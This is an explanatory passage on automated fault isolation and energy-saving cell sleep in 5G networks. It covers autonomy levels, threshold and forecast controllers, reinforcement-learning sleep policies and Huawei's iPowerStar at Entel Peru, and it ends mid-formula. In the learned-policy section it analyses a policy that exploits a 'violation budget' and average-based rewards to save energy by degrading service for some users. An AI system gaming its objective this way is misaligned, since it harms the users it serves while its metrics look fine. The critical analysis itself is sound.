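# AI-driven fault isolation and predictive traffic control in 5G radio networks: what can go wrong when the network acts on its own

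## The 5G radio network and the parts that software now controls

A mobile phone network has two main parts. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and antennas that exchange radio signals with phones. The core network is a set of servers, usually in a handful of data centres, that checks each subscriber's identity, sets up connections and passes traffic to other networks and the internet. 5G is the fifth generation of mobile network technology, and its technical standards come from 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies. Operators began selling 5G in 2019, and most still run it beside 4G, often from the same masts.

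For a long time engineers ran the RAN largely by hand, setting thresholds, reading alarms and sending out technicians. This has become hard to sustain, as a control room now receives more alarms in a day than its staff can meaningfully read, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026). TM Forum, an industry association of operators and their suppliers, claims in *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* that human error during network changes causes the overwhelming majority of outages.

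Operators have therefore handed parts of the work to software. It forecasts how much traffic each site will carry, switches equipment off in quiet hours to save electricity, and looks for the component or setting that caused a fault (fault isolation). Engineers call a system a closed loop if it measures, decides, acts and measures again without waiting for a person. Some loops follow fixed rules written by an engineer, such as "switch this cell off after 1 a.m. if its load is below 10%". Others use machine learning, in which a program derives the rule from past data. Company announcements often call both kinds "AI", although the two go wrong in different ways.

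### From the handset to the core network

An idle phone measures the signals that nearby base stations broadcast and selects a station with a strong enough signal. When the user makes a call, the phone sends a short request and the base station grants it radio capacity. The core network authorises the call and locates the other party. The voice then travels as small data packets, about fifty a second, from the phone to the antenna, through the base station's processing unit, along a fibre or microwave link to the core, and on to the other party. In many networks a 5G phone drops to 4G for the call because the operator has not yet enabled voice over 5G. Switching off a 4G cell can therefore affect calls made by 5G customers.

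A site is the place where antennas are mounted on a mast or rooftop. A cell is the area and frequency band that one set of antennas serves. In a common layout, antennas face three directions and use several bands in each, so a site with four bands in each direction has twelve cells.

Signals around 700 or 800 MHz travel far and get through walls, but an operator may own only 10 MHz of spectrum there in each direction. Around 3.5 GHz an operator may have up to 100 MHz, which carries much more data over a shorter distance. Operators therefore keep a low-band coverage cell on at all times so that phones always have a signal, and add higher-band capacity cells for busy periods. Only the capacity cells can be put into sleep mode at night. This works as long as the coverage cell reaches every spot the capacity cell served, which depends on hills, buildings and how well the operator's maps match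 them.

To share a cell among users, the base station divides its band into physical resource blocks (PRBs) and reassigns them many times a second. A 100 MHz 5G cell with the usual settings has 273 blocks and reassigns them every half millisecond. PRB load is the share of blocks in use. If 41 of the 273 are in use on average, the load is 15%.

A 3.5 GHz cell at 15 per cent load may not be safe to switch off. The 41 blocks in use, each 360 kHz wide, occupy nearly 15 MHz, while a 10 MHz 4G coverage cell has 50 narrower blocks, 9 MHz in all. Even if the 3.5 GHz cell spends a quarter of its time receiving, its downlink traffic would overfill the coverage cell, which also has its own users. In practice, other capacity cells at the site usually carry the excess. Software that reads only the percentage load, and not the cell's size, has too little information to decide whether to switch the cell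 off.

Handover moves a phone's connection from one cell to another. The phone regularly reports how strongly it receives the neighbouring cells. Once a neighbour has been stronger than the current cell by a set margin for a set time, the base station sends the phone a command to switch. Cell sleep also depends on handover, because the software must move connected phones to neighbouring cells with room for them before it puts a cell to sleep.

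Engineers monitor the network through alarms and performance counts. Equipment sends an alarm when it detects a failure in itself, such as an overheating amplifier or a broken link. Base stations also count events (connections attempted, calls dropped, data carried), and the management system collects the counts, commonly every fifteen minutes, and turns them into key performance indicators (KPIs). A cell can pass all its self-checks, and so raise no alarm, while serving nobody. This is a silent cell fault, and only the KPIs or customers' complaints reveal it. In the traffic counters, the faulty cell can look just like one that software has deliberately put to sleep.

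### What can be switched off, and why operators do it

In industry benchmarks, the RAN usually accounts for around three quarters of a mobile operator's energy use. Much of that energy is not spent carrying traffic. A cell with no users still broadcasts the signals that phones need to find it, and its amplifiers and processors stay powered. At night, a base station's energy use falls far less than its traffic, and operators want to cut consumption when traffic is low.

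They can do so at several scales. The durations below are typical values; products differ.

| What goes off | For how long | What users can lose |
|---|---|---|
| A transmission symbol, the smallest unit of time in the signal (about 36 microseconds at a common 5G setting) | Microseconds to milliseconds | Almost nothing, perhaps a slight delay |
| Some of a cell's transmitting antennas (antenna muting) | Seconds to hours | Speed, and some signal at the cell's edge |
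| A carrier, one continuous block of spectrum within a band | Minutes to hours | Speed at busy moments |
| A whole capacity cell (cell sleep) | Often several hours at night | Speed, and the signal itself where no other cell reaches |

The methods at the top of the table save energy through many tiny pauses, and a mistake corrects itself almost at once. Further down, more hardware can power off, so each decision saves more, but the equipment takes longer to come back. A sleeping cell may need seconds or minutes to restart, which is too slow when a crowd is leaving a stadium. Manufacturers do not use these terms consistently. 3GPP counts each carrier in each direction as a separate cell, so what one vendor calls "carrier shutdown" another calls cell sleep.

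*Why Telefónica’s Journey to Autonomous Network Level 4 Depends on Operations* (Operator Watch, 2026) reports rough energy-saving figures from a talk by Nilmar Seccomandi David, who directs the autonomous-network programme at the Spanish group Telefónica. He suggested that conventional power-saving features cut RAN consumption by 20–30% compared with a network that uses none. AI that chooses better when and how to activate them might add 5–10%, and newer hardware another 20–30%. These are an executive's estimates, with no published measurement behind them. If they are about right, most of the energy that software saves comes from features that don't use machine learning, and machine learning adds a much smaller amount.

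### Where the control software runs

The base station makes the fastest decisions. Its scheduler assigns resource blocks about every half millisecond and can blank an unused symbol at the same time. These decisions happen too quickly for anyone to approve each one, but an engineer can switch the feature on or off, set its limits, and check the KPIs afterwards.

Slower decisions come from the management system, the central software an operator uses to configure thousands of sites. It works with the fifteen-minute counters and sends out new settings over minutes, hours or days. It handles nightly cell-sleep schedules and most fault isolation. At this pace a person could review every change, so leaving out human review is the operator's choice.

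Open RAN adds more places for software to control the network. It is a set of published interfaces, most of them from an industry group called the O-RAN Alliance, that let an operator combine radio equipment and control programs from different companies. Its architecture includes two controllers. The near-real-time controller acts within roughly ten milliseconds to one second and runs small programs called xApps, which might steer individual phones between cells. The non-real-time controller is in the management layer, takes a second or longer, and runs programs called rApps, which might forecast tomorrow's traffic or send the faster controller a policy such as "prefer the low band on this site tonight".

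rApps appeal to operators because they can buy an energy-saving one from one company and a fault-finding one from another. Both may then change settings on the same cell, even if the suppliers have never tested the two programs together. Deployment is still tentative in places. Operator Watch reports that Telefónica is testing an Ericsson service that delivers rApps from Amazon's cloud, starting with anomaly detection.

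### The autonomy scale

Operators rate how much control they have handed to software on a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. 3GPP and TM Forum both use it. 3GPP's *Levels of autonomous network* (2022) sorts the work of running a network into five kinds of task, and the level depends on whether people or software do each one. Awareness means collecting alarms and measurements. Analysis means working out what is wrong or what is about to happen. Decision means choosing a remedy, and execution means carrying it out. Intent handling translates a goal, such as "use as little energy as possible but keep speeds above this value", into instructions for the other tasks, and reports whether the network meets the goal.

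| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2, preliminary | Software | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3, intermediate | Software | Software | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4, advanced | Software | Software | Software | Software | Shared |
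| 5, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Responsibility shifts most between Levels 3 and 4. In a Level 3 energy-saving system, engineers still help decide which cells may sleep. At Level 4, they set the goal and define how the software may interpret it, and the software chooses the cells, hours and thresholds. 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* gives a human-reviewed decision the highest authority, at every level, when it conflicts with one generated by the system. This safeguard works only if someone reviews the system's decision, and the table does not require anyone to do so at Level 4 before the decision takes effect. The operator decides who approves which changes.

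People also still handle exceptions at Level 4, a job that 3GPP's table has no column for. In June 2026 the Australian broadband company NBN Co, working with Ericsson, obtained a Level 4 validation from TM Forum for a system that handles atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades wireless broadband. According to Ericsson, as reported in Telecoms Tech News, the system predicts the degradation, isolates its cause, applies a fix and automatically reverses it if necessary, without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". Anything outside that flow still goes to a person. The same article cites the research firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling. The amount of human work left at Level 4 therefore depends heavily on how often exceptions occur, which the label "Level 4"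 does not indicate.

Autonomy levels record whether people or software do the work, not how well the software decides. Software that put the wrong cells to sleep every night without human help would still score highly. Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, made a related criticism in TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, saying that an assessment should also look at whether customers' experience has improved.

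A high autonomy level does not prove that a network uses machine learning either, because 3GPP explicitly counts rule-based control among the means to autonomy. TM Forum shares the same table of levels but interprets it somewhat differently. Its Andy Tiller told TelecomTV that Level 4 is, by definition, the point where AI-based automation enters specific parts of the network.

### A grade for a task, not for a network

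In TM Forum's description of the levels, Level 4 applies to "select scenarios" and only Level 5 applies to "all scenarios". A scenario is one kind of work on one part of the network, such as fault management on the RAN. An operator may therefore announce in a press release that it has "reached Level 4" when it has a single Level 4 scenario and runs nearly everything else by hand.

An operator gets a grade by filling in a questionnaire on each of the five kinds of task for the scenario. Qian Bing had little faith in self-assessment and predicted that, without external review, every operator would be graded Level 4 by 2025. TM Forum has since added a validation service, in which reviewers compare claimed scores with evidence.

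Its *ANLAV Report* (2025) on Globe, a Philippine operator, illustrates how such a review works. One top mark requires the system to predict when a fault will occur, "based on intelligent models". For security faults, Globe's system reads the expiry date of a digital certificate and warns the operator in advance, and the reviewers accepted that as a prediction. The warning is equally useful to the engineer on duty whether it comes from a date lookup or a model. But the lookup only applies a fixed rule, and it earned the same mark as a model that forecasts the failure of an optical component.

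Operators report automating some tasks much further than others. The consultancy Bain, which works with TM Forum, compiled scores from 45 operators in *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks*. Energy-efficiency optimisation, which in a radio network largely means turning equipment off, averaged 3.9. Fault management averaged 2.7. Managing changes to equipment and configuration, the work in which TM Forum locates most human error, averaged only 1.9. Operators scored themselves and chose which tasks to submit, so the averages probably overstate the industry's progress.

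### How far deployment had come in 2026

In May 2026 TM Forum put the industry between Levels 1.5 and 2.1. This figure comes second-hand from ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the trade publication RCR Wireless. Other estimates are similar. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* reports an average of 1.9 across network domains from a joint survey with TM Forum, and Bain places most operators between 1 and 2 when it considers all their work.

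TM Forum has also published higher figures. Its chief technology officer, George Glass, gave an average of 2.5 in an undated interview with TelecomTV, and its website places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. Telecoms Tech News reports that in one TM Forum survey, 21% of respondents reported Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. These numbers come from different samples and questions, and nearly all are based on operators' own answers, so no single average summarizes them well. A fair reading is that operators are around Level 2, where software carries out the commands but people still make the decisions.

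The count of certified scenarios is growing much faster than the average. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports TM Forum's latest count as 53 Level 4 certifications at 20 operators, up from 15 at six operators a year before, with 87% of them in Asia. Some certifications are narrower than the Level 4 label suggests. For example, the Malaysian network DNB's validation for RAN fault management covers three of five fault categories, according to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026).

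A few systems already act on live radio networks at scale. China Mobile runs autonomous fault management in regions with 660 million subscribers, according to ovr.news. In Germany, Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, in production since November 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to watch for traffic surges at large events. In *MINDR AI agents in the network* (2026), the company claims that the system triggered more than 100 remedial actions at Christmas markets in its first month without human involvement, and that it has identified 237,000 events in 2026. The second figure counts detections rather than actions, and neither figure measures how many of the actions helped.

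O2 Telefónica, Telefónica's German arm, is a good example of a programme somewhere in the middle. The group began its Autonomous Network Journey in 2021 in Spain, Germany and Brazil. It estimates that it was at about Level 1.1 then and ended 2025 at 3.42, and it aims for 3.75 in 2028 and Level 4 in 2030. Telefónica calculates the figure by grading each activity in each part of each country's network and combining the results, using its own adaptation of TM Forum's method. The score is therefore a poor basis for comparison with other operators. It also hides large differences between parts of the network. Operator Watch notes that the internet-protocol layer scores highest in all three countries and the cloud systems lowest. Germany's score is not public, because the slide with the national results left out the countries' names. Telefónica's board now tracks the autonomy level alongside revenue,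 which gives managers a reason to want the level to rise.

The group counted 12 individual uses at Level 4 at the end of 2025 and has since raised the count to 15, out of more than 500 AI applications in production. Most of the Level 4 uses that Operator Watch describes are outside the radio network: a simulation of the German transport network, the repair of faults in data links, and self-healing in the 5G core. A German system that analyses the health of cells is not yet at Level 4. TelecomTV's *Digital twin puts O2 Telefónica mobile network on autopilot* quotes O2 Telefónica's Mallik Rao on the company's "reaching Level 4", but the system that reached it is a digital twin, a software model in which planners can try out changes such as a different antenna height.

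O2 Telefónica uses software in its radio network to forecast traffic, diagnose faults and save energy, the three jobs that concern operators most. People are involved in each to a different degree. A forecasting engine predicts data use at individual sites, which the company says is meant to help technicians plan new capacity. A generative-AI assistant named NOA, which RCR Wireless covered in March 2026, suggests diagnostic steps and possible solutions to engineers, who decide whether to act on them. Energy saving is the closest to a closed loop, because software controls frequency bands and capacity according to demand. The company has also used a Nokia product that throttles back base stations in quiet periods and, according to TelecomLead's *O2 Telefonica deploys Nokia’s AVA for Energy SaaS solution*, monitors service quality while doing so.

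O2 Telefónica claims that its AI-based features lower electricity costs in the antenna network by around ten per cent. RCR Wireless repeats the claim without giving a baseline. If the network already used conventional power-saving features, ten per cent would be at the top of the range that Telefónica's programme director considers achievable with AI. It would be less than he expects from conventional features alone if the comparison is with a network that had none. The figure does not convert directly into energy saved, because costs also depend on electricity prices and contracts, and it does not show how often a cell was off when somebody needed it.

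## How software decides to switch off antennas and cells

Whether a cell is off when someone needs it depends on how the software decides to switch cells off. Operators use three kinds of controller. A threshold rule compares the current load with fixed limits. A forecast-based controller estimates the load minutes or hours ahead and checks that the remaining cells can carry it. A learned policy is a decision procedure that a program developed by trial and error. Commercial products often combine them.

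### Threshold rules

In *Data-driven Energy Efficiency Modelling in Large-scale Networks* (2024), López-Pérez, De Domenico and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer Huawei, set out a rule for 4G and 5G that resembles those in commercial equipment. The operator first uses phones' signal reports to pair each capacity cell with the coverage cell that overlaps it most. A coverage cell qualifies if phones in the capacity cell report it often enough and a large enough share of those reports show a strong enough signal. A pairing can pass these tests even if a few phones, perhaps in one basement, never receive the coverage cell's signal.

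The rule uses the number of connected phones and the resource blocks in use, averaged over a short time window. The capacity cell may go to sleep only if it has few connected phones and the two cells combined use few downlink blocks and few uplink blocks. It then orders its phones to hand over to the coverage cell's frequency. If they do so within a set time, usually tens of seconds, the cell shuts down. Otherwise it cancels the shutdown. The coverage cell can wake the capacity cell when any one of its own phone count, downlink block use or uplink block use exceeds a limit. Switching takes about three seconds in either direction.

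This example applies the rule to a capacity cell and a coverage cell on the same mast during an invented evening. Both are 4G cells with 100 blocks each, and the example ignores the uplink and the number of phones. The capacity cell may sleep once the two cells together have used fewer than 40 blocks for ten minutes. It wakes once the coverage cell, which by then carries all their traffic, has used more than 60 blocks for one minute. The last column shows the result of a cruder rule with a single limit of 40 blocks and no waiting time.

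| Time | Blocks in use, both cells together | Limits of 40 and 60, with waiting times | Single limit of 40, no waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:50 | 46 | On | On |
| 23:00 | 38 | On, waiting | Switches off |
| 23:10 | 37 | Switches off | Off |
| 23:20 | 43 | Off | Switches on |
| 23:30 | 39 | Off | Switches off |
| 23:40 | 44 | Off | Switches on |
| 23:50 | 38 | Off | Switches off |
| 00:00 | 63 | Switches on at 00:01 | Switches on |

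With the single limit, the cell changes state six times in an hour, although traffic barely changes until midnight. Engineers call this flapping. Every switch-off forces the connected phones to move to another cell, and this handover can fail. *Holistic Energy Performance Management* (Masoudi, Ganjalizadeh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the equipment maker Ericsson, warns that aggressive, uncoordinated shutdown risks bursts of handovers, lost throughput and hardware wear from repeated power cycling.

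A cell can flap, or switch on and off repeatedly, even when traffic is steady if the sleep rule is based on the wrong number. Suppose the coverage cell uses 30 blocks and the capacity cell 20, and a rule puts the capacity cell to sleep whenever the coverage cell is below 40. The 20 blocks move to the coverage cell, raising it to 50, so the rule wakes the capacity cell. The coverage cell then drops back to 30, and the cycle repeats. Adding up the blocks in both cells before putting the capacity cell to sleep, as López-Pérez and colleagues do, removes this fault.

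The gap between the two limits can cause a missed switch-off. If traffic falls to 50 blocks and stays there all night, the capacity cell never sleeps, although the coverage cell has room for 50. The waiting time can also slow users' connections until the capacity cell is back. When the coverage cell passes 60 blocks, it has 40 in reserve, and a crowd leaving a concert may fill those in less than a minute. A lower waking limit or a shorter wait would protect users better but cause more switching.

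The gap between the two thresholds has some support in theory. Mathematicians have proved that the best shutdown policy for a single server with bursty arrivals has two thresholds, but López-Pérez and colleagues know of no such result for more than one server. Nobody can derive the right thresholds for a city of overlapping cells from first principles, so engineers pick them by experience or software tunes them.

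Antenna muting follows the same pattern. In the typical policy that Masoudi and colleagues describe, a radio with 64 transmitting branches drops to 32 or 16 once the load has stayed below a limit for a set time. Phones may then report a poorer channel, and the base station sends data to them more slowly or gives them more resource blocks. Muting can therefore raise the load figure that triggered it, so it also needs a gap between the limits for switching branches off and on.

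Some equipment also shuts down in stages, which reduces the harm from a wrong switch-off. According to Masoudi and colleagues, a carrier first stops sending data but keeps broadcasting reference signals, a state from which it can return in under 10 milliseconds. If the load stays low, it then powers down most of its amplifiers and radio circuits, cutting its power use by up to 90%.

### What 3GPP standardises

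3GPP has standardised the settings and messages for such rules, but not the values. Its 5G data model defines each load limit as a threshold and a length of time. One such pair applies to the capacity cell before it sleeps, and another to the neighbouring cells that would take over its traffic. A third pair determines when the capacity cell wakes, and it also applies to the neighbouring cells because a sleeping cell has no load to measure.

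An operator can also block energy saving at certain hours. In a proposed 3GPP correction, *Rel-19 CR TS 28.541 correct ES related attributes* (2025), Huawei pointed out that the definition of the start and end times conflicted with the example beside it. If one supplier had followed the definition and another the example, their equipment could have blocked energy saving at different hours.

Either the management system or the base station can make the decision, according to 3GPP's *Solutions for energy saving*. In the centralised version, the management system collects load measurements from the capacity cell and its neighbours, decides, and orders the capacity cell into an energy-saving state. The cell may hand its traffic over to the neighbours before it changes state and sends a notification. To wake the cell, the management system monitors the neighbours' load and orders the cell out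 of the energy-saving state. In the distributed version, the management system tells the base station which cells overlap and which limits apply, and enables the function. The base station then decides alone, and engineers receive a notification after each change.

The handover step in the centralised procedure is optional, so a product can follow the standard without the safeguard in López-Pérez and colleagues' rule, which keeps a cell on if its phones cannot move to another cell. The official goal does not protect callers either. 3GPP defines it as the highest possible energy efficiency, measured in bits carried per joule, and a voice call carries so few bits that dropping it hardly changes the ratio. Callers are protected by the limits that the operator sets. The operator may also give some services or customers more weight than others in the decision, and 3GPP explicitly leaves those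 weights unstandardised.

### Controllers that forecast

A threshold rule can respond only to load that has already arrived. A forecast-based controller uses each cell's load history, usually in steps of 15 minutes to an hour, to predict its load for the next interval or the whole next day. It then calculates whether the cells that stay on could carry the total load, and issues either a command to sleep or wake or a timetable of hours when cells may sleep.

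Blocks in different cells carry different amounts of data, so the controller has to convert the capacity cell's expected traffic into coverage-cell blocks. Suppose it forecasts that the capacity cell will carry 12 megabits per second between 23:15 and 23:30, and each coverage-cell block carries 0.5 megabits per second. The traffic will then need 24 blocks. The coverage cell's own users need another 25, and the controller adds a margin for forecast error, say 15, for a total of 64 out of 100 blocks. If users still get the promised speed at a load of 70 blocks, the capacity cell may sleep. For midnight, when a concert ends, the same calculation might give 95, and the controller would wake the cell at 23:55.

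Acting on a forecast avoids both problems with the threshold rule in the example. The cell can sleep at a load of 50 blocks if the forecast shows no rise, and it can wake before the crowd arrives. Masoudi and colleagues expect machine-learning forecasts to reduce "false sleeps", in which a cell shuts down and restarts almost at once. They also argue that it is often too late to react once a KPI has crossed its limit, so a controller should act on predicted load with a cautious margin. This approach depends on the operator knowing how large its forecast errors usually are.

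The same team used a simulation to estimate how much power a base station could save if its controller always knew when an idle period was coming. They modelled a single 5G carrier whose base station holds back non-urgent data for up to 60 milliseconds, so that many short pauses merge into a few long ones. At an average PRB load of 6.5%, the delay cut power consumption by 58% and left throughput unchanged. At a load of 25%, average throughput held up, but the lowest throughput fell from 0.66 to 0.26 megabits per second. A real controller would lack this perfect foresight, so it would save less or do more damage to service.

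Engineers can also use prediction to test settings before any customer experiences them. López-Pérez and colleagues built a tool for this with data from live 4G and 5G cells. A simulation written by experts calculates how long each capacity cell would sleep under a given set of limits and where its users would go. Machine-learning models then estimate the resulting energy use and user speeds. The tool can assess limits that nobody has yet tried in the network, which simple trial and error cannot do safely. But it does not model delay, and it takes the pairing of cells as given, so it could recommend a setting that leaves someone without a signal in a spot the coverage cell does not reach.

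### Learned policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Its policy is the rule that selects an action based on the current state, such as traffic, channel quality and which units are asleep. After each action the program computes a reward, a number that is higher when the result is better, and adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The policy should also respect constraints, such as a limit on lost data. To avoid settling on the first tolerable policy, the program explores, which means it tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict well. Exploring in a live network means experimenting on customers, so researchers usually begin with simulations or recorded traffic.

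Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks*, a study from Linköping University and Ericsson, simulated one base station with four radio units. The policy can keep each unit awake or choose one of four sleep modes for it, lasting from 71 microseconds to one second. That gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible actions. Some users send urgent packets that the base station drops if they miss a deadline, and others need a minimum throughput. The simplest reward in the study is

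reward = share of power saved − excess packet loss − throughput shortfall.

Each term is a fraction, and exceeding a requirement counts as a bonus. Because the terms are added together, energy savings can offset bad service. If putting one more unit to sleep saves a further 25% of the power but makes another 20% of urgent packets miss their deadline, the reward still rises by 0.05, so the program learns to put that unit to sleep.

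This reward also has no memory, whereas the limits in the study apply to averages over time. Levina and colleagues therefore add a reward machine, which works like a counter of service debt. With a counter of length L, the update after each step is

new count = old count + L × (observed loss − permitted loss), with the added term rounded to a whole number.

The count stays between zero and L. The policy receives a penalty of count ÷ L at every step until the count returns to zero. A second counter works the same way for throughput.

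In an invented example, the permitted loss is 4% and the policy loses 24% of urgent packets in one step. With L = 100, the counter rises to 20, a penalty of 0.2. Each step without any loss then lowers the counter by 4, so it returns to zero after five such steps. With L = 10, the bad step raises the counter to 2, which is the same penalty, but a step without loss would lower it by only 0.4. That rounds to zero, so the counter never falls. Rounding of this kind may help explain why the policy with the short counter was more cautious in the simulation.

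Levina and colleagues trained policies with both counter lengths, with the simple reward, and with a standard method that adjusts the weight of each penalty during training. The policy with L = 100 saved the most energy and stayed close to the permitted limits. It also changed sleep modes most often, and the reward does not account for hardware wear.

It did this by using what Levina and colleagues call a "violation budget". Because the limit applied to an average, the policy let service fall below it for a while in difficult situations and made up for it later. The network can therefore save energy by giving users worse service just when radio conditions are already poor. The study's formal limits apply to each user, but the reward averages losses over a group, so several good connections can mask one person's bad one.

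*Kairos* (Salvat Lozano, Ayala-Romero and colleagues, 2025) gives the learning program much less freedom. The base station follows a fixed routine. It sends all waiting data in as short a burst as it can, falls silent, and holds back new data until the oldest has waited for a set time. While silent, it uses the deepest sleep mode it can enter and leave within that time. The program learns only how long the wait should be. It runs as an xApp and chooses a new value every 200 milliseconds, based on the size and spacing of recent data bursts.

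Every service on the cell has its own maximum delay, and the program tries to stay within each limit at every step, not just on average. Delays vary at random, so the program predicts their whole range rather than a single value. It penalises any waiting time for which the 99.5th percentile of the predicted delay exceeds the limit. This makes violations rare but cannot rule them out.

During training, the program explores by adding random variation to the waiting time. Without prior training, it needed about 150 seconds, or 750 decisions, to meet the delay targets consistently. This harmed no users because the traffic was recorded. On a live cell, users would be subject to this trial and error for two and a half minutes unless the operator had trained the program beforehand.

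Salvat Lozano and colleagues tested the method on a commercial 5G radio unit, using traffic patterns recorded from cells in Madrid in 2024. It cut power consumption by 72% at the recorded load with a delay limit of 64 milliseconds, and by 15% at four times that load with a limit of 2 milliseconds. The largest savings depend on two deeper sleep modes that the team simulated, because the radio unit supports only the lightest mode, which uses about a third less power than idling.

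In a comparison with two other learning programs, Kairos saved about the same amount of energy. When new services joined the cell, however, the other two exceeded the delay limits by 19.7% and 51% at the 99th percentile, while Kairos kept violations negligible.

Both studies cover sleep periods of a second or less. A policy that shuts down a whole cell for hours has far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes, and each mistake lasts longer.

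### The system at Entel Peru

The Peruvian operator Entel has documented a commercial system, Huawei's iPowerStar, that adjusts cell sleep in a live network. *ANL Assessment and evidences* (2026) sets out Entel's case for an autonomy score of 3.39 in energy saving under TM Forum's questionnaire. The material consists of the operator's own explanations and screenshots, with no independent measurement. TelecomTV's *From Ambient Site to Autonomous Network* describes Huawei's wider work with Entel.

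Base stations send their counters to a management server every 15, 30 or 60 minutes, and iPowerStar collects them from there, along with the network's settings. It treats each sector, the group of cells that face one direction, as a unit. Entel Peru calls the sector's coverage cell the "basic" cell.

The program first fits a curve for each sector that relates average download speed to PRB load. An engineer enters a guaranteed speed. If the curve falls to that speed at a load of 30%, the basic cell may carry a load of at most 30% while the capacity cells sleep. The guarantee applies to the average user in the sector, so many people can get less.

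The program then predicts how heavily the basic cell would be loaded with the capacity cells off, and it forbids sleep in periods when the guarantee would fail. In the remaining periods, a threshold rule switches the capacity cells off when the sector's load is low and back on when the basic cell's load passes a limit. A wrong forecast can therefore allow sleep in a period when it should have been forbidden, but the threshold rule can still switch the cells back on during that period.

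The limits are fixed within each day. The system's distinguishing feature is that it revises them daily, based on how well service has held up. To do this, it combines seven indicators into one weighted score, for which Entel Peru gives example weights.

| Indicator | Weight |
|---|---|
| Download throughput | 0.50 |
| Share of calls dropped | 0.15 |
| Success in setting up a radio connection | 0.10 |
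| Success in setting up a data channel (E-RAB) | 0.10 |
| Upload throughput | 0.05 |
| Success of handovers to another frequency | 0.05 |
| Success of handovers within a frequency | 0.05 |

E-RAB is a 4G term, so the example probably concerns 4G cells. The program computes the score for the latest day and subtracts a weighted score for the last seven days. If the difference is above an upper bound, the program raises the load limit for shutdown by one step, so capacity cells can sleep at higher loads. If the difference is below a lower bound, it reduces the limit. Between the two bounds, it leaves the limit unchanged and continues monitoring. The program adjusts a second limit, on the number of connected users, in the same way.

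Entel Peru illustrates this with seven daily scores: 2.1, 2.3, 2.0, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5 and 1.9. It does not publish the day weights, the two bounds or the step size. With equal weights, the seven scores average 2.26, and the latest day is 0.36 below that. If the average covers only the six earlier days, it is 2.32 and the latest day is 0.42 below it. Whatever the weights, the latest day cannot be above the average, because 1.9 is the lowest score of the week. If the lower bound were −0.2 and the step two percentage points, a load limit of 20% would drop to 18%. With a lower bound of −0.5, the limit would stay at 20% even though the latest day was the worst of the week.

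On the fifth day, by contrast, the score of 2.6 was 0.4 above the average of the previous four days. With an upper bound of 0.2, the program would have raised the limit and let cells sleep at higher loads, two days before the score fell to its lowest point. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether such a change caused the fall.

#### What the weights reward

Download throughput makes up half the score. Entel Peru does not explain how the program turns each indicator into points. If all seven indicators use the same scale, one extra point for download throughput cancels a loss of 3.3 points for dropped calls. A gain of 0.7 points for download throughput would offset a loss of one point each for dropped calls and both kinds of failed set-up. The weights suit someone who streams video and notices speed. They suit a caller much less, since a voice call needs very little throughput but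 must connect and stay connected.

People who lose their signal completely may not appear in the score. A phone that finds no cell cannot send a connection request, so the base station counts no failed attempt. If that phone used to have a slow connection at the edge of the cell, its absence can raise the average download speed. The program monitors coverage and signal quality separately, and Entel Peru's log from the end of December 2025 lists cells where they had deteriorated. A statistical check on individual indicators can also override the daily adjustment.

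None of the seven indicators measures energy. The system saves energy because its rule increases sleep after a day of good results. Entel Peru says the system "continuously explores more aggressive carrier shutdown strategies" while maintaining performance. This is what reinforcement learning calls exploration, carried out on paying customers in small daily steps. It can find savings that an engineer setting a fixed limit would have been too cautious to try, but it finds the limit of acceptable service partly by letting service fall below it.

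A score can also improve for reasons unrelated to cell sleep. In an office district, Saturday's traffic is light and downloads are fast, which may raise the score and lead the program to loosen the limit just before Monday. Entel Peru describes a model that accounts for traffic when judging whether throughput has deteriorated, but it describes no such correction for the daily score. The program can also miss a slow decline, because the seven-day average falls along with the score. If the score slipped by 0.02 a day, the latest value would be only 0.08 below the average of the previous seven days. It would never cross a lower bound of −0.1, even though the score would have lost a whole point after fifty days. The guaranteed speed sets a minimum for the most heavily weighted indicator, but not for the others.

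It is hard to judge how much of this is machine learning. Entel Peru names Q-learning as one way to set the highest permitted load, but does not publish the reward the algorithm would use. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value of each possible action. The daily comparison, as described, is a feedback rule that an engineer could write in a few lines of code.

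Once the program has chosen new limits, it writes the commands for the network equipment and schedules them for automatic delivery. In Ooredoo Kuwait (2026), which documents the same product, the program starts from the strongest energy-saving measure that still meets basic coverage requirements. It simulates the effects of different settings, including on download throughput and poor coverage, and combines the predictions into a weighted score. A setting that pushes a cell's performance below its target incurs a large penalty, which makes it harder for fast downloads to make up for a failure elsewhere. The program recommends the highest-scoring setting, but an employee has to confirm it before it goes to the network. The screenshots from Entel Peru show the corresponding option set to "Automatic".

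## Wrong traffic forecasts and what they cost

A controller that puts cells to sleep can make two mistakes. It can turn off a cell that users need to get the promised service (a wrong switch-off), or leave on a cell that could safely have slept (a missed switch-off). A better forecast makes both mistakes rarer, but with any given forecast, an operator can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

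When the network misses a chance to switch off a cell, the operator pays for some extra electricity at a known price. A wrong switch-off instead affects customers, and the harm doesn't appear on the operator's bills. How bad it is depends on who happens to be in the cell. Perhaps nobody notices, or perhaps a hundred people can't send messages.

### When it pays to switch a cell off

A controller has to decide whether a capacity cell should sleep for the next quarter of an hour. Let p be the probability that users will need the cell, and E the value of the energy that sleep saves. H is the harm of a wrong switch-off, less the electricity it saves anyway. If the cell sleeps, there is a gain of E with probability 1 − p and a loss of H with probability p. If it stays on, there is neither. Sleep therefore pays on average only if

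(1 − p) × E > p × H

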